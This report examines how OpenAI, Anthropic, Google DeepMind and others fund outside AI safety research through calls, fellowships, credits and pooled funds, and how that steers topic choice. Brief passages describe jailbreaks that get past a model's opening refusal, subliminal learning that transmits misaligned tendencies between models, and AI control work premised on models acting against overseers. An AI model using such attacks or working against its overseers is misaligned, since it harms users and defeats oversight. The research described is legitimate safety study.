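# Grant Programs Run by Frontier AI Developers and Their Influence on Outside Safety Research

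## How AI developers pay for outside safety research

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ researchers to study AI safety, which covers both people's misuse of AI systems and the risk that a system acts against what its makers and users intend. Since 2023 they have also supported external safety research, which is safety work by people whom no frontier developer employs, such as researchers at universities and nonprofits. The support comes as grants, fellowships, free use of models, and gifts to shared funds.

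Researchers who depend on grants tend to study what grants fund. A company that funds work on a specific problem may therefore be choosing what they study, and a company that sells AI systems has an interest in which of those systems' faults researchers examine.

### Why companies fund people they do not employ

The companies' stated reasons for funding outside safety research have changed over time. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a shared fund with several philanthropists. OpenAI explained that industry had advanced AI capabilities quickly and academic safety research had to catch up. Two months later OpenAI opened its own call for applications, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, with more emphasis on recruiting new researchers. It invited people with no experience of alignment research, the branch of safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

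By February 2026, the case for funding outside research had become one about division of labor. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power, but have no advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. It adds that today's dominant methods may fail on much stronger systems, in which case the field will need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work", that is, research whose success does not depend on the same assumptions as the companies' own. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that millions of AI agents, built by different organizations, will soon trade and negotiate with one another, and that no single lab can make such a system safe.

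The companies also benefit from the outside research they fund. Anthropic reports that over 35% of past participants in its fellowship later joined the company full-time, and one fellow's method for blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) became a key component of the safeguards on its products. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) sought datasets, tests and insights that could inform OpenAI's own safety work as well as the wider field. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output) in-house because such work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". That remark is about work by Anthropic's employees, but outside work on the same topics presumably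 has both kinds of value too. The for-profit value does not count against the research, because a safeguard that stops jailbreaks protects the public even when a company profits from it.

Outside researchers lack money, computing power and access to models, and the developers' programs relieve these shortages to very different degrees. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $60,000 over a four-month fellowship, while OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers at most $1,000 of credits. The programs do the least to provide access to unreleased models. OpenAI's credits work only on its publicly available models, and Anthropic's similar credit program, the External Researcher Access Program, also excludes nonpublic and experimental models. Participants in the safety fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April get no access to the company's internal systems.

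### Four forms of support

The most visible form is the cash grant awarded through a call, or request for proposals. The company publishes the problems it wants studied and its conditions for funding, researchers submit proposals, and reviewers choose among them. Most of the company's influence comes before any research starts, because it chooses the problems and sets the conditions. In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic opened a call for tests of how AI models affect users' wellbeing, and published guidance from its own safeguards staff on what makes such a test rigorous. According to Vota's *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (2026), grantees typically receive $500,000 to $1.5 million and must disclose the funding, and Anthropic will neither veto nor embargo their findings. A call can also limit who leads the research. Under the rules of Google DeepMind's joint call,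 as given in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, for-profit companies may take part in a project but cannot lead one.

A fellowship pays a person for a fixed number of months to do research under a mentor from the company's staff. At Anthropic, the mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it, so fellows have a real choice, but only among ideas the company proposed.

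Research credits are free or discounted use of a developer's models or computing services, given in place of cash. A developer that gives credits influences research more through its tool than through its list of suggested topics, because credits can be used only on its own products. Thinking Machines Lab, a younger developer, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models further. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes the company's list of suggested directions as "non-exhaustive on purpose", but every proposal must be for an experiment that Tinker can run on an open-weight model, one that anyone may download and modify.

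A pooled fund has several contributors, and a separate body usually selects the projects. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, launched one such fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as governments and foundations. The fund had reached £27 million by the time UK AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, came from OpenAI. OpenAI states that its money does not influence the selection, which is made by expert reviewers and a moderation board.

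The separation between the companies that contribute money and the people who select grants can weaken. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, first administered the AI Safety Fund, the companies' shared fund from 2023. In June 2025 the institute announced that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum, the four companies' own industry body, has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. OpenAI made a more recent contribution of this kind in November 2026, when it pledged $2 million to an international research network on AI and children, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*.

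| Program | Form | Year | Announced size | Who selects projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum: AI Safety Fund | Pooled fund | 2023 | Over $10M | Run by the Meridian Institute, then by the Forum |
| OpenAI: Superalignment Fast Grants | Call | 2023 | $10M | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Researcher Access Program | Credits | Reopened 2025 | Up to $1,000 each | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: Fellows Program | Fellowship | 2025 | Over 200 fellows to date | Mentors propose, fellows choose |
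| UK AISI: Alignment Project | Pooled fund | 2025 | £27M by 2026 | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| OpenAI: mental health grants | Call | 2025 | Up to $2M | Panel of internal researchers and experts |
| OpenAI: Safety Fellowship | Fellowship | 2026 | One pilot cohort | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind: multi-agent safety | Call | 2026 | Up to $10M | Run jointly with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others |
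| Thinking Machines Lab: safety research grants | Credits | 2026 | Up to $50,000 each | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Anthropic: wellbeing grants | Call | 2026 | $5M | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: research on AI and children | Pooled fund | 2026 | $2M from OpenAI | Run by an international coalition's research network |

The announced sizes of these programs overstate what the developers pay, because other funders contribute. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was OpenAI's partner in the Fast Grants. His philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, contributed to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project and is a partner in Google DeepMind's call. Schmidt or his philanthropy is therefore involved in every program here of $10 million or more.

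One much larger sum is a borderline case. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to the company, was finalizing more than $130 million in grants in June 2026, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. The grants program covered four areas: the safety of AI models, biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

### Paying for research and steering it

A grant steers researchers if it changes which problems they work on. A large grant can steer nobody if the recipients would have done the same work anyway, while a small one may change a whole career. Deciding whether a grant steered anyone therefore requires judging what would have happened without the program.

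Suppose a developer offers a two-year grant to build a lie detector for language models, and three researchers might win it. Ana already plans to build one, and a foundation is willing to fund it, so the developer's grant would not change her topic. Ben studies how AI agents from different companies might collude, but he can't find funding for that, so he applies to work on lie detection instead. If he wins, his two years are redirected effort, meaning research time that a program moves from one safety problem to another. Clara works on medical imaging and has never done safety research. If she wins, her two years are added effort, meaning research time that a program brings into safety from outside the field.

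The grant steers both Ben and Clara, but only Ben's move takes a researcher away from another safety problem. Even Ana's grant has some effect, since the foundation can now spend its money on somebody else. The public record would look much the same in each case, with a name, a sum, and eventually a paper on lie detection. Readers can therefore learn little from a list of grantees about how far a program steers researchers, unless someone also finds out what the grantees were doing before and what other offers they had.

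Grant programs may also influence the work of applicants they reject. OpenAI's mental health call drew more than 1,000 entries for at most $2 million in funding, and the Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the Forum picked its latest grantees from over 100 proposals. Some of the unsuccessful applicants presumably spent weeks on a topic they would otherwise have left alone, and a few may have kept working on it. Others submitted a plan they already had.

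The developers' programs as a whole raise the questions of whether the problems that the companies choose favor their own products, and how much research effort the programs redirect compared with independent funders. Independent funders here are foundations, donors and public bodies that are not frontier developers, but their money may still be tied to AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of some major donors depend heavily on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote that the next wave of safety philanthropy was waiting for AI companies to list their shares.

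### Why the choice of problem matters

The argument for caring about problem choice depends on whether someone else would have done the work. If one of many groups working on a question failed, another would publish something similar within months, so funding the first group only brings the result forward by those months. But if a grant draws away the only person who would ever have studied a question, the question goes unstudied, and nobody notices the loss because the study never began. On this view, Ben's departure from agent collusion could do more harm than his lie detector does good, even if he builds a very good one.

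Some funders reason in a similar way. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a partner in Google DeepMind's multi-agent call, expects market forces to deal with some of the problems that arise when agents interact and others to "fall through the gaps". Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* presents the money as a way to fill those gaps. The same reasoning can be used to judge any developer's call. A company already has a commercial reason to fix faults that drive customers away, so a grant aimed at such a fault probably pays for research that would have happened anyway.

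The main objection is that a question may have gone unasked because it is a poor one. Researchers left to themselves can crowd into an unproductive area, and developers see many failures of their own systems before outsiders do, so they may know better which problems are urgent. If so, Ben's move would be an improvement. When new models arrive every few months, a safeguard that comes six months sooner may also be more valuable than an original question that takes five years to answer.

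A dispute among safety researchers in May 2026 shows how hard it is to judge such cases. Braun (2026) complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives work against ambitious research. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that one ambitious program, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms in detail, had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done something more useful.

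The objection shows that steering outside research can do good or harm, depending on the problems chosen, but it is weaker when several companies steer in the same direction. OpenAI's 2023 call and Anthropic's current fellowship both name interpretability and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check on their own. If Shlegeris is right about mechanistic interpretability, programs like these have drawn outsiders into a mistake that the companies' own staff were already making, but if he is wrong, they have brought more researchers to a good idea. OpenAI concedes that nobody yet knows which approaches will last, and that uncertainty is a reason to want some outsiders who choose their problems independently of developers' lists.

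## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants: how one call set its problems

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the team's four-year plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

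On December 14, 2023, OpenAI presented its Superalignment team's first paper and announced the Superalignment Fast Grants for people outside the company. The paper was about weak-to-strong generalization, which is how a strong model behaves when it learns from a weaker supervisor. This topic was also the first research direction in the call for grant applications.

### What OpenAI offered and asked for

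OpenAI's $10 million program offered academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers grants of $100,000 to $2 million each. Projects were to last one to two years, according to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a listing from the University of Technology Sydney. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI generally hoped to pay the computing money directly to students rather than to their universities, so that the students could decide how to use it. Students who needed more computing could apply for an ordinary grant.

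Applicants needed no experience in alignment. They had about nine weeks to apply, until February 18, 2024, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. It advised them to keep the main application short and to describe their background, their concrete plan and why the work mattered for aligning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The last request was a mild filter, because newcomers could propose almost any technical project but had to explain its value in terms of the problem as OpenAI saw it.

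OpenAI asked little of grantees beyond a brief email every quarter and public results at the end of the grant. It also planned to hold office hours and invite grantees to a Slack group with its own researchers and others who worked on alignment. These arrangements gave grantees regular contact with the company's staff, but gave OpenAI no power to redirect a project once it had started. A student hoping for a second year of funding may still have had a reason to listen to the staff, since OpenAI said it hoped to continue the fellowship program if the first year went well.

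It is unclear how much of the $10 million came from OpenAI. The company announced the program "in partnership with Eric Schmidt" but didn't say how much each contributed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI team member who wrote that he was excited to have made the program happen, thanked Schmidt for his support without naming a sum. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue* quotes an announcement that says only "together with" Schmidt. Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming and wants to build tools*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, says that "a portion" came from Schmidt.

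The only specific estimate of how the funding was split comes from a reader's comment on a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, and that OpenAI was publicizing and administering the program. The estimate is plausible but unconfirmed, since the comment cites no source. If it is right, OpenAI set the problems for $10 million of research and paid for at most $5 million of it.

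### The directions in the call

OpenAI's case for the program began with how companies train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The method works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI believed that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within ten years. It gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of code. If nobody can tell whether the code is safe to run, human feedback on it is unreliable.

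OpenAI named three directions in particular. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers assume that people's feedback to superhuman models will be unreliable, and study what strong models learn from such weak supervision and how to control what they learn. Under interpretability, OpenAI asked, among other things, whether researchers could build a lie detector for AI. In scalable oversight, researchers try to improve the feedback by having AI systems help people evaluate the output of other AI systems. For instance, a model might point out suspicious lines in a long program so that a person has to check only those.

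The call then listed other topics: honesty, adversarial robustness (whether a model still behaves well when someone tries to make it misbehave), tests and testbeds, chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer), "and more."

The three main directions closely matched the team's own work. On its public forum, OpenAI introduced Pavel Izmailov, one of the weak-to-strong paper's lead authors, as a researcher focusing on weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability. OpenAI's researchers also continued to work on scalable oversight. They trained models to find mistakes in code, and in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) they thanked Leike and Sutskever for "their vision of superalignment."

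Weak-to-strong generalization was new, but the other two directions already had funding from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, had recommended $15.7 million for alignment projects found through its own open call, whose topics included interpretability and better techniques for human feedback.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody in 2023 could test how to supervise a superhuman model, because there were none. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogy instead. They put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor and a large one in the place of the superhuman model. For each task they did the following:

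1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. These weak labels contained the small model's mistakes.
2. They trained the large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. This was the ceiling.

The student's score usually falls somewhere between the supervisor's and the ceiling. Burns and colleagues measured its position with the performance gap recovered:

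gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores zero.

The result was hard to predict. Training rewards the student for agreeing with the weak labels, including the wrong ones, so the student might learn to repeat its supervisor's mistakes. But a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training text. It may need the labels only to identify the task, and then do it using what it has already learned.

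The team used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest original training run used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, reward modeling, and 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. A reward model predicts which of several replies a person would prefer, and RLHF uses its predictions to train a chat model.

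| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | Best simple improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Typically about half, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as student | Rewarding the student's confidence: nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% at best when supervisor and student were close in size | Moving up through models of intermediate size |
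| Reward modeling | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% | Further training on the task's text without labels; a large gap remained |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On the language questions, they improved a great deal when the team added a training term that rewarded them for being confident in their own answers even when the weak labels contradicted them. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, the added term did slightly worse than plain training.

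Large jumps in ability caused the difficulty in chess, so the team had each model supervise a slightly larger one, with two intermediate sizes before the largest. This produced only small gains on the language questions and none in reward modeling.

The students copied some mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct answers often rose early in training and then dropped before the first pass through the data was over, because the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

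Reward modeling was the task closest to the way OpenAI trains its products, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and they presented their improvements as proofs of concept that nobody should deploy yet. Outsiders could not repeat the reward-modeling experiment because it used proprietary data from ChatGPT's training. OpenAI did release code, and the language and chess tests work with any pair of weaker and stronger models.

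Burns and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in the analogy. GPT-4 learned from text written by people who could do these tasks, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out of it. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not come from such text. Future models will probably also be very good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included, while GPT-4 had little practice at predicting a smaller model's mistakes. Copying the supervisor could therefore be a bigger problem with future models than it was in the experiment.

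### How the paper became the first item

A few days before the launch, Collin Burns presented the work to researchers at an alignment event. In his talk, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns (2023) announced more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper over the following year, and $7 million in grants for weak-to-strong generalization and other areas of superalignment. More than a fifth of the planned money was therefore for outsiders who built on a single company paper. OpenAI later dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants, according to a note on the talk's web page.

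Burns also worked to make the topic easy to take up. He told the audience that it needed little computing power, that it was closer to ordinary machine learning than any other alignment direction he knew, and that people could find the question interesting without caring about alignment. He expected them to do "much better than us." For a researcher in another field, changing topics usually means months of reading before any useful result. The talk and the released code shortened that period, and the grants funded the rest of it. Burns was mainly trying to add to the total effort on safety, since he was recruiting machine learning researchers in general rather than those already working on another safety problem.

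OpenAI lists five of the paper's twelve authors as contributors to the grants announcement: Burns, Izmailov, Aschenbrenner, Leike and Sutskever. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) introduced the paper as "a new research direction for superalignment." The paper and the call appeared on the same day, so outsiders had no time to criticize the approach before OpenAI offered to fund more work on it.

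That is a weakness in the process, but it would have been odd for the team to leave out the direction it thought most promising. The paper also openly reported what had failed, and an outsider who wanted to show that the whole approach would not work had the code and might have been able to get funding to do it.

### Who got the money, and what followed

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of recipients, the number of applications, or any evaluation of the program. The limits on grant size give only a rough idea of how many grants it made. Ten million dollars would pay for five of the largest grants or a hundred of the smallest, and some of the money could have gone to fellowships. Recipients can be identified only if they mention the grant in a paper or their university announced it.

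Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda acknowledge a Superalignment Fast Grant in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). The paper argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, or word fragments, of a model's reply, so an attacker who gets the model past its opening refusal can often get a harmful answer. Its topic, adversarial robustness, was on OpenAI's open list, and it concerns the models of 2024 more than superhuman ones. The acknowledgments also name two computing clusters, a Princeton fellowship and two further grants, so some version of the paper would probably have existed without OpenAI's money.

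Panda also appears in *Grantmaking*, a list of projects funded by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI with money from Open Philanthropy. His project there is about protecting alignment against jailbreaks and related attacks, a subject close to that of the earlier paper. He resembles Ana, the researcher in the first section's example who already had a topic and another willing funder. The same list includes a project by Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, who is using weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs. So within a few years, an independent funder was paying for work on the direction OpenAI had introduced.

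A third likely recipient is Yu Meng, an assistant professor at the University of Virginia. *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), a September press release, opens with the call's premise that superintelligence could be just a decade away.

Theorists took up the weak-to-strong problem quickly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared five months after the original paper and draws on an older literature about weak supervision, in which simple programs label training data cheaply but imperfectly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on a student's errors in classification tasks, as well as bounds on its calibration, or how well its confidence matches how often it is right.

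The 2025 paper concludes that a student should not train on weak labels for too long, which agrees with the drop in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw. It also concludes that the weak supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated. This is discouraging because OpenAI intended the supervisors to be people judging work they could not follow. The theory is more encouraging for tasks with numerical answers. Under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree, so a student's departures from its labels may be improvements.

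Nothing in these papers shows that the call caused them. The theorists may have read the original paper, found the question interesting and needed no grant, as Burns had hoped. If so, OpenAI influenced their work through the paper, and counting only its grants would leave out that influence.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, three months after grant applications closed, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team ten months into its four-year plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that an investigation in The New Yorker later listed the dissolution among several signs that OpenAI had given safety less priority. The grants ran for one to two years, so most recipients would have had much of their work still ahead of them. The dissolution did not cancel their projects, but part of the program's appeal had been contact with the people who wrote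 the research agenda, and some of those people had left.

### An in-house agenda or an open invitation

The plan Burns described in his talk was partly an attempt to get outsiders to work on OpenAI's agenda, since a prize for the best work on a company's paper can reward little else. The final program was looser. OpenAI put the prize money into grants that were also open to people with other ideas, asked for almost nothing in return, and funded at least one project outside the program's three main directions. It could have demanded far more if it had wanted to control outside research.

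The list still had influence despite the loose conditions. OpenAI was "especially excited" to bring in people new to the field, who are the least able to judge whether a list of important problems is a good one. An experienced alignment researcher could have disagreed with the call and proposed something from the open list, but a physicist or computer vision specialist would have been more likely to start with the problems at the top. OpenAI also chose the recipients and has not explained how, so outsiders cannot tell whether a proposal on honesty, for example, had the same chance as one on weak-to-strong generalization.

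Whether that influence was harmful depends largely on how neglected the problems were. Interpretability and better human feedback already had an independent funder, so OpenAI's money added to existing support. The best example of the call opening up a neglected problem is therefore weak-to-strong generalization, which was also the topic most clearly taken from OpenAI's own work. Burns and colleagues argue that most earlier research was either limited to theory and toy problems or studied people supervising the models of the day. Machine learning researchers had worked on noisy labels for years, but few had asked what happens when the student is far more capable than the teacher. The two readings of the call are compatible here. The problem was neglected partly because OpenAI had only just found a way to study it, and it is hard to see who else would have paid for work on it in 2023.

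The case for an imposed agenda would be stronger if weak-to-strong grants had drawn people away from other safety problems. There is no sign of that among the few identifiable recipients. Qi and Panda's paper is on a different subject, and Panda had independent money for similar work. But this is a tiny sample, and it leaves out the applicants who rewrote their plans to match the call and then got nothing. A list of awards and a short survey of applicants' earlier work would provide much better evidence.

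The larger risk for researchers who followed OpenAI's list was that the company would change it. The priority areas for OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, announced in April 2026, included safety evaluation, ethics, privacy-preserving methods and the oversight of AI agents. They still included robustness, from the open list of 2023, but not weak-to-strong generalization or interpretability. A doctoral student who took up weak-to-strong generalization for the 2024 fellowship could have seen the team behind it dissolve within months and the topic disappear from the company's list before the student finished the degree.

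## Fellowships: how company mentors choose the projects

Jan Leike and Collin Burns, former Superalignment team members who were among the people behind OpenAI's 2023 call, are on Anthropic's published list of potential mentors for its 2026 fellows. OpenAI's call named problems and left applicants to write their own plans, whereas a fellowship mentor usually starts with a particular project and looks for someone to do it.

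Anthropic launched its Fellows Program in late 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and the company had found that backing talented newcomers sped up progress "towards our AI safety priorities." It also wanted safety research to draw on more varied perspectives. These aims can conflict, because a newcomer who works on Anthropic's priorities adds labor to an existing plan, and a new perspective is most useful when it can change that plan.

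### From a pitch to a paper

Before anyone applies, Anthropic decides which staff will act as mentors and in which areas. By late 2026 it listed scalable oversight, adversarial robustness, mechanistic interpretability and security. It also listed AI control (preventing disasters even if a model is working against its overseers), model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally) and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately build or set up to show a suspected failure, so they can study it).

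Applicants need no doctorate, publications or machine learning experience, but they must program fluently in Python. Those who pass the technical assessments and interviews hear mentors pitch projects, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor. Fellows then work full-time for four months towards a public result, usually a paper. The stated goal in the first call for applications was for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper.

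The pay is high for a training program. In its 2026 calls for applications, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over four months, plus $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, so mentors can generally propose only projects that can be done with tools available outside the company.

The length of the program has changed more than once. The pilot promised fellows six months from the start. FindRoles' *Anthropic AI Safety Fellow, US*, a copy of the mid-2025 posting, describes about two months with a possible extension of four more, so fellows presumably had to show potential within weeks to get the full six months. The current version lasts four months, again with a possible extension.

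A four-month program that ends in a paper also favors experiments on existing models, whoever the mentor is, because fellows can run them and write them up in that time. Four months is rarely enough for someone new to the field to develop a theory of what makes an AI system's goals stable, and Anthropic asks for empirical projects anyway. OpenAI's Fast Grants lasted one to two years, which allowed more time for slow work.

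### Subliminal learning, from fellowship to *Nature*

The best-known result from the program is probably subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers took a "teacher" model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too.

The researchers also tested misaligned teacher models, which gave malicious-seeming answers. Scientific American reported that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the training data, yet the student models still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. According to Anthropic, the effect occurs only if teacher and student share the same base model. Alex Cloud, one of the fellows, said that when certain students learn to resemble a teacher in one way,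 they tend to become similar in others. The mechanism remains unclear. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, traits such as a favorite animal are also much simpler than the ones that matter for safety.

Anthropic credits the project to two fellows, Cloud and Minh Le, among others. Their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, a Berkeley research group outside the company. The program's first fellows were due to choose projects in March 2025, and the study appeared as a preprint by the end of that year. *Nature* published it in 2026, Hughes reported in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. By then Cloud was described as a machine learning researcher at Anthropic and no longer as a fellow.

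Anthropic names the people on the project but does not say who proposed it. Projects in the program usually begin as a mentor's pitch. If Marks pitched this one, the paper is an example of a company employee choosing an outsider's problem. If Evans did, an independent researcher used Anthropic's fellows and money to pursue his own question. Cloud or Le may also have changed the original pitch so much that the question became theirs.

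Whoever proposed the project, its finding was awkward for AI companies, including Anthropic. Developers often train models on text written by other models, and the study suggests that filtering out the bad parts may not make such text safe. In this case, at least, having a mentor employed by Anthropic did not prevent an unwelcome result.

### What the success rates count

More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. As the program grew, Anthropic changed how it reported their success, and the figures are not directly comparable.

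| Anthropic's call | Publication | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort, March 2025 | Aim: a first or joint first-author paper for every fellow | No earlier fellows to report on |
| May and July 2026 cohorts | Over 80% in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% in previous cohorts received a full-time offer |
| Reinforcement learning track, September 2026 | Over 80% in one earlier cohort produced papers | 25–50% in previous cohorts received a full-time offer |
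| Safety program, January 2027 cohort | Over 65% of fellows have published work | Over 35% from past cohorts joined to work on safety |

The publication rate appears to have fallen from over 80% to over 65%, but fellows may be no less productive. The later figure seems to cover everyone since early 2025, including people who finished recently and may still be writing. However, Anthropic first claimed 80% for its "previous cohorts" and later for "one of our earlier cohorts," which suggests that at least one other cohort had done less well or had not finished. Mentors might also have less time for each fellow in a program that grows more than tenfold in under two years.

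One hiring figure counts fellows who received offers (40% or more), and the other counts fellows who joined Anthropic (35%). Some fellows turn offers down, so both figures could describe the same hiring results. If nearly all of the 200 fellows belonged to past cohorts, at least about 70 have gone to work at Anthropic.

### Tracks outside safety research

In 2026 Anthropic extended the program beyond safety. The posting for its reinforcement learning track lists five kinds of fellow: safety, security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. The track's possible projects include building practice tasks "to improve Claude models at capabilities that are within your domain of expertise." They also include building practice tasks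 related to safety and studying generalization.

The systems track is further from safety. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a copy of the posting for January 2027, mentions building a simulator for AI chip workloads and adding support for different chips to an open-source project. Some of this work could still help safety research indirectly, because fellows may build infrastructure for other fellows' projects.

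Anthropic also changed its description of the program. In the call for May and July 2026, the purpose was to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent." In the later reinforcement learning posting, it was to "foster AI research and engineering talent." Anthropic sought people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" in the first call, but in the later one it asks more generally for people who want to make AI safe and beneficial for society.

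Anthropic distinguishes between safety and capabilities work, and calls some of the new projects "capabilities-focused." It supports the capabilities fellows itself, while its safety and security fellows get program support from Constellation, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Anthropic also said it was working to separate the applications, and by the January 2027 round the systems and reinforcement learning tracks had their own posting and a workspace in San Francisco.

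Someone who spends four months making Claude better at chemistry is doing product development, even if Anthropic does not formally employ them. Anthropic is still recruiting safety fellows, and the expansion is not evidence that it has cut back on them. But an "Anthropic Fellow" is no longer necessarily a safety researcher, and the postings do not list the number of places in each track. In the mid-2026 round, Anthropic also considered applicants for every track by default, and all tracks paid the same. An applicant who wanted to work on safety could therefore have been placed in capabilities, and one who applied for engineering could have been placed in safety.

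The line between the safety program and the systems track is unclear even for individual projects. In one project, fellows built AI agents that found flaws worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money. Anthropic describes this project as security research to people applying for the safety program, and as an example of engineering-heavy work to people applying for the systems track.

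### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's fellowship is newer, and less is known about how it works. The pilot runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. OpenAI gives fellows a monthly stipend, computing support, credits for its public models and a mentor from its staff. It expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Like Anthropic's fellows, they can work from Constellation's offices in Berkeley.

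The priority areas described earlier also include "scalable mitigations" and "high-severity misuse domains." The list is open-ended, and OpenAI invited social scientists and privacy specialists as well as computer scientists. But it was especially interested in "empirically grounded" work. The fellowship therefore seems poorly suited to the foundational and conceptual research that OpenAI had wanted from outsiders two months before, though OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project may support such work.

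OpenAI has not said whether its mentors pitch projects, as Anthropic's do, or fellows bring their own. It promised to notify successful applicants by July 25, but it does not appear to have published their names, number or projects. The program is still under way and has no results from which to judge how much the mentors' interests determine the fellows' projects.

OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The Next Web observed that the program has outsiders study safety questions "at arm's length" and does not restore the internal teams. The program cannot entirely replace those teams, because every fellow needs a mentor inside the company. When safety staff leave, a company can supervise a narrower range of projects.

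### Company mentors in MATS

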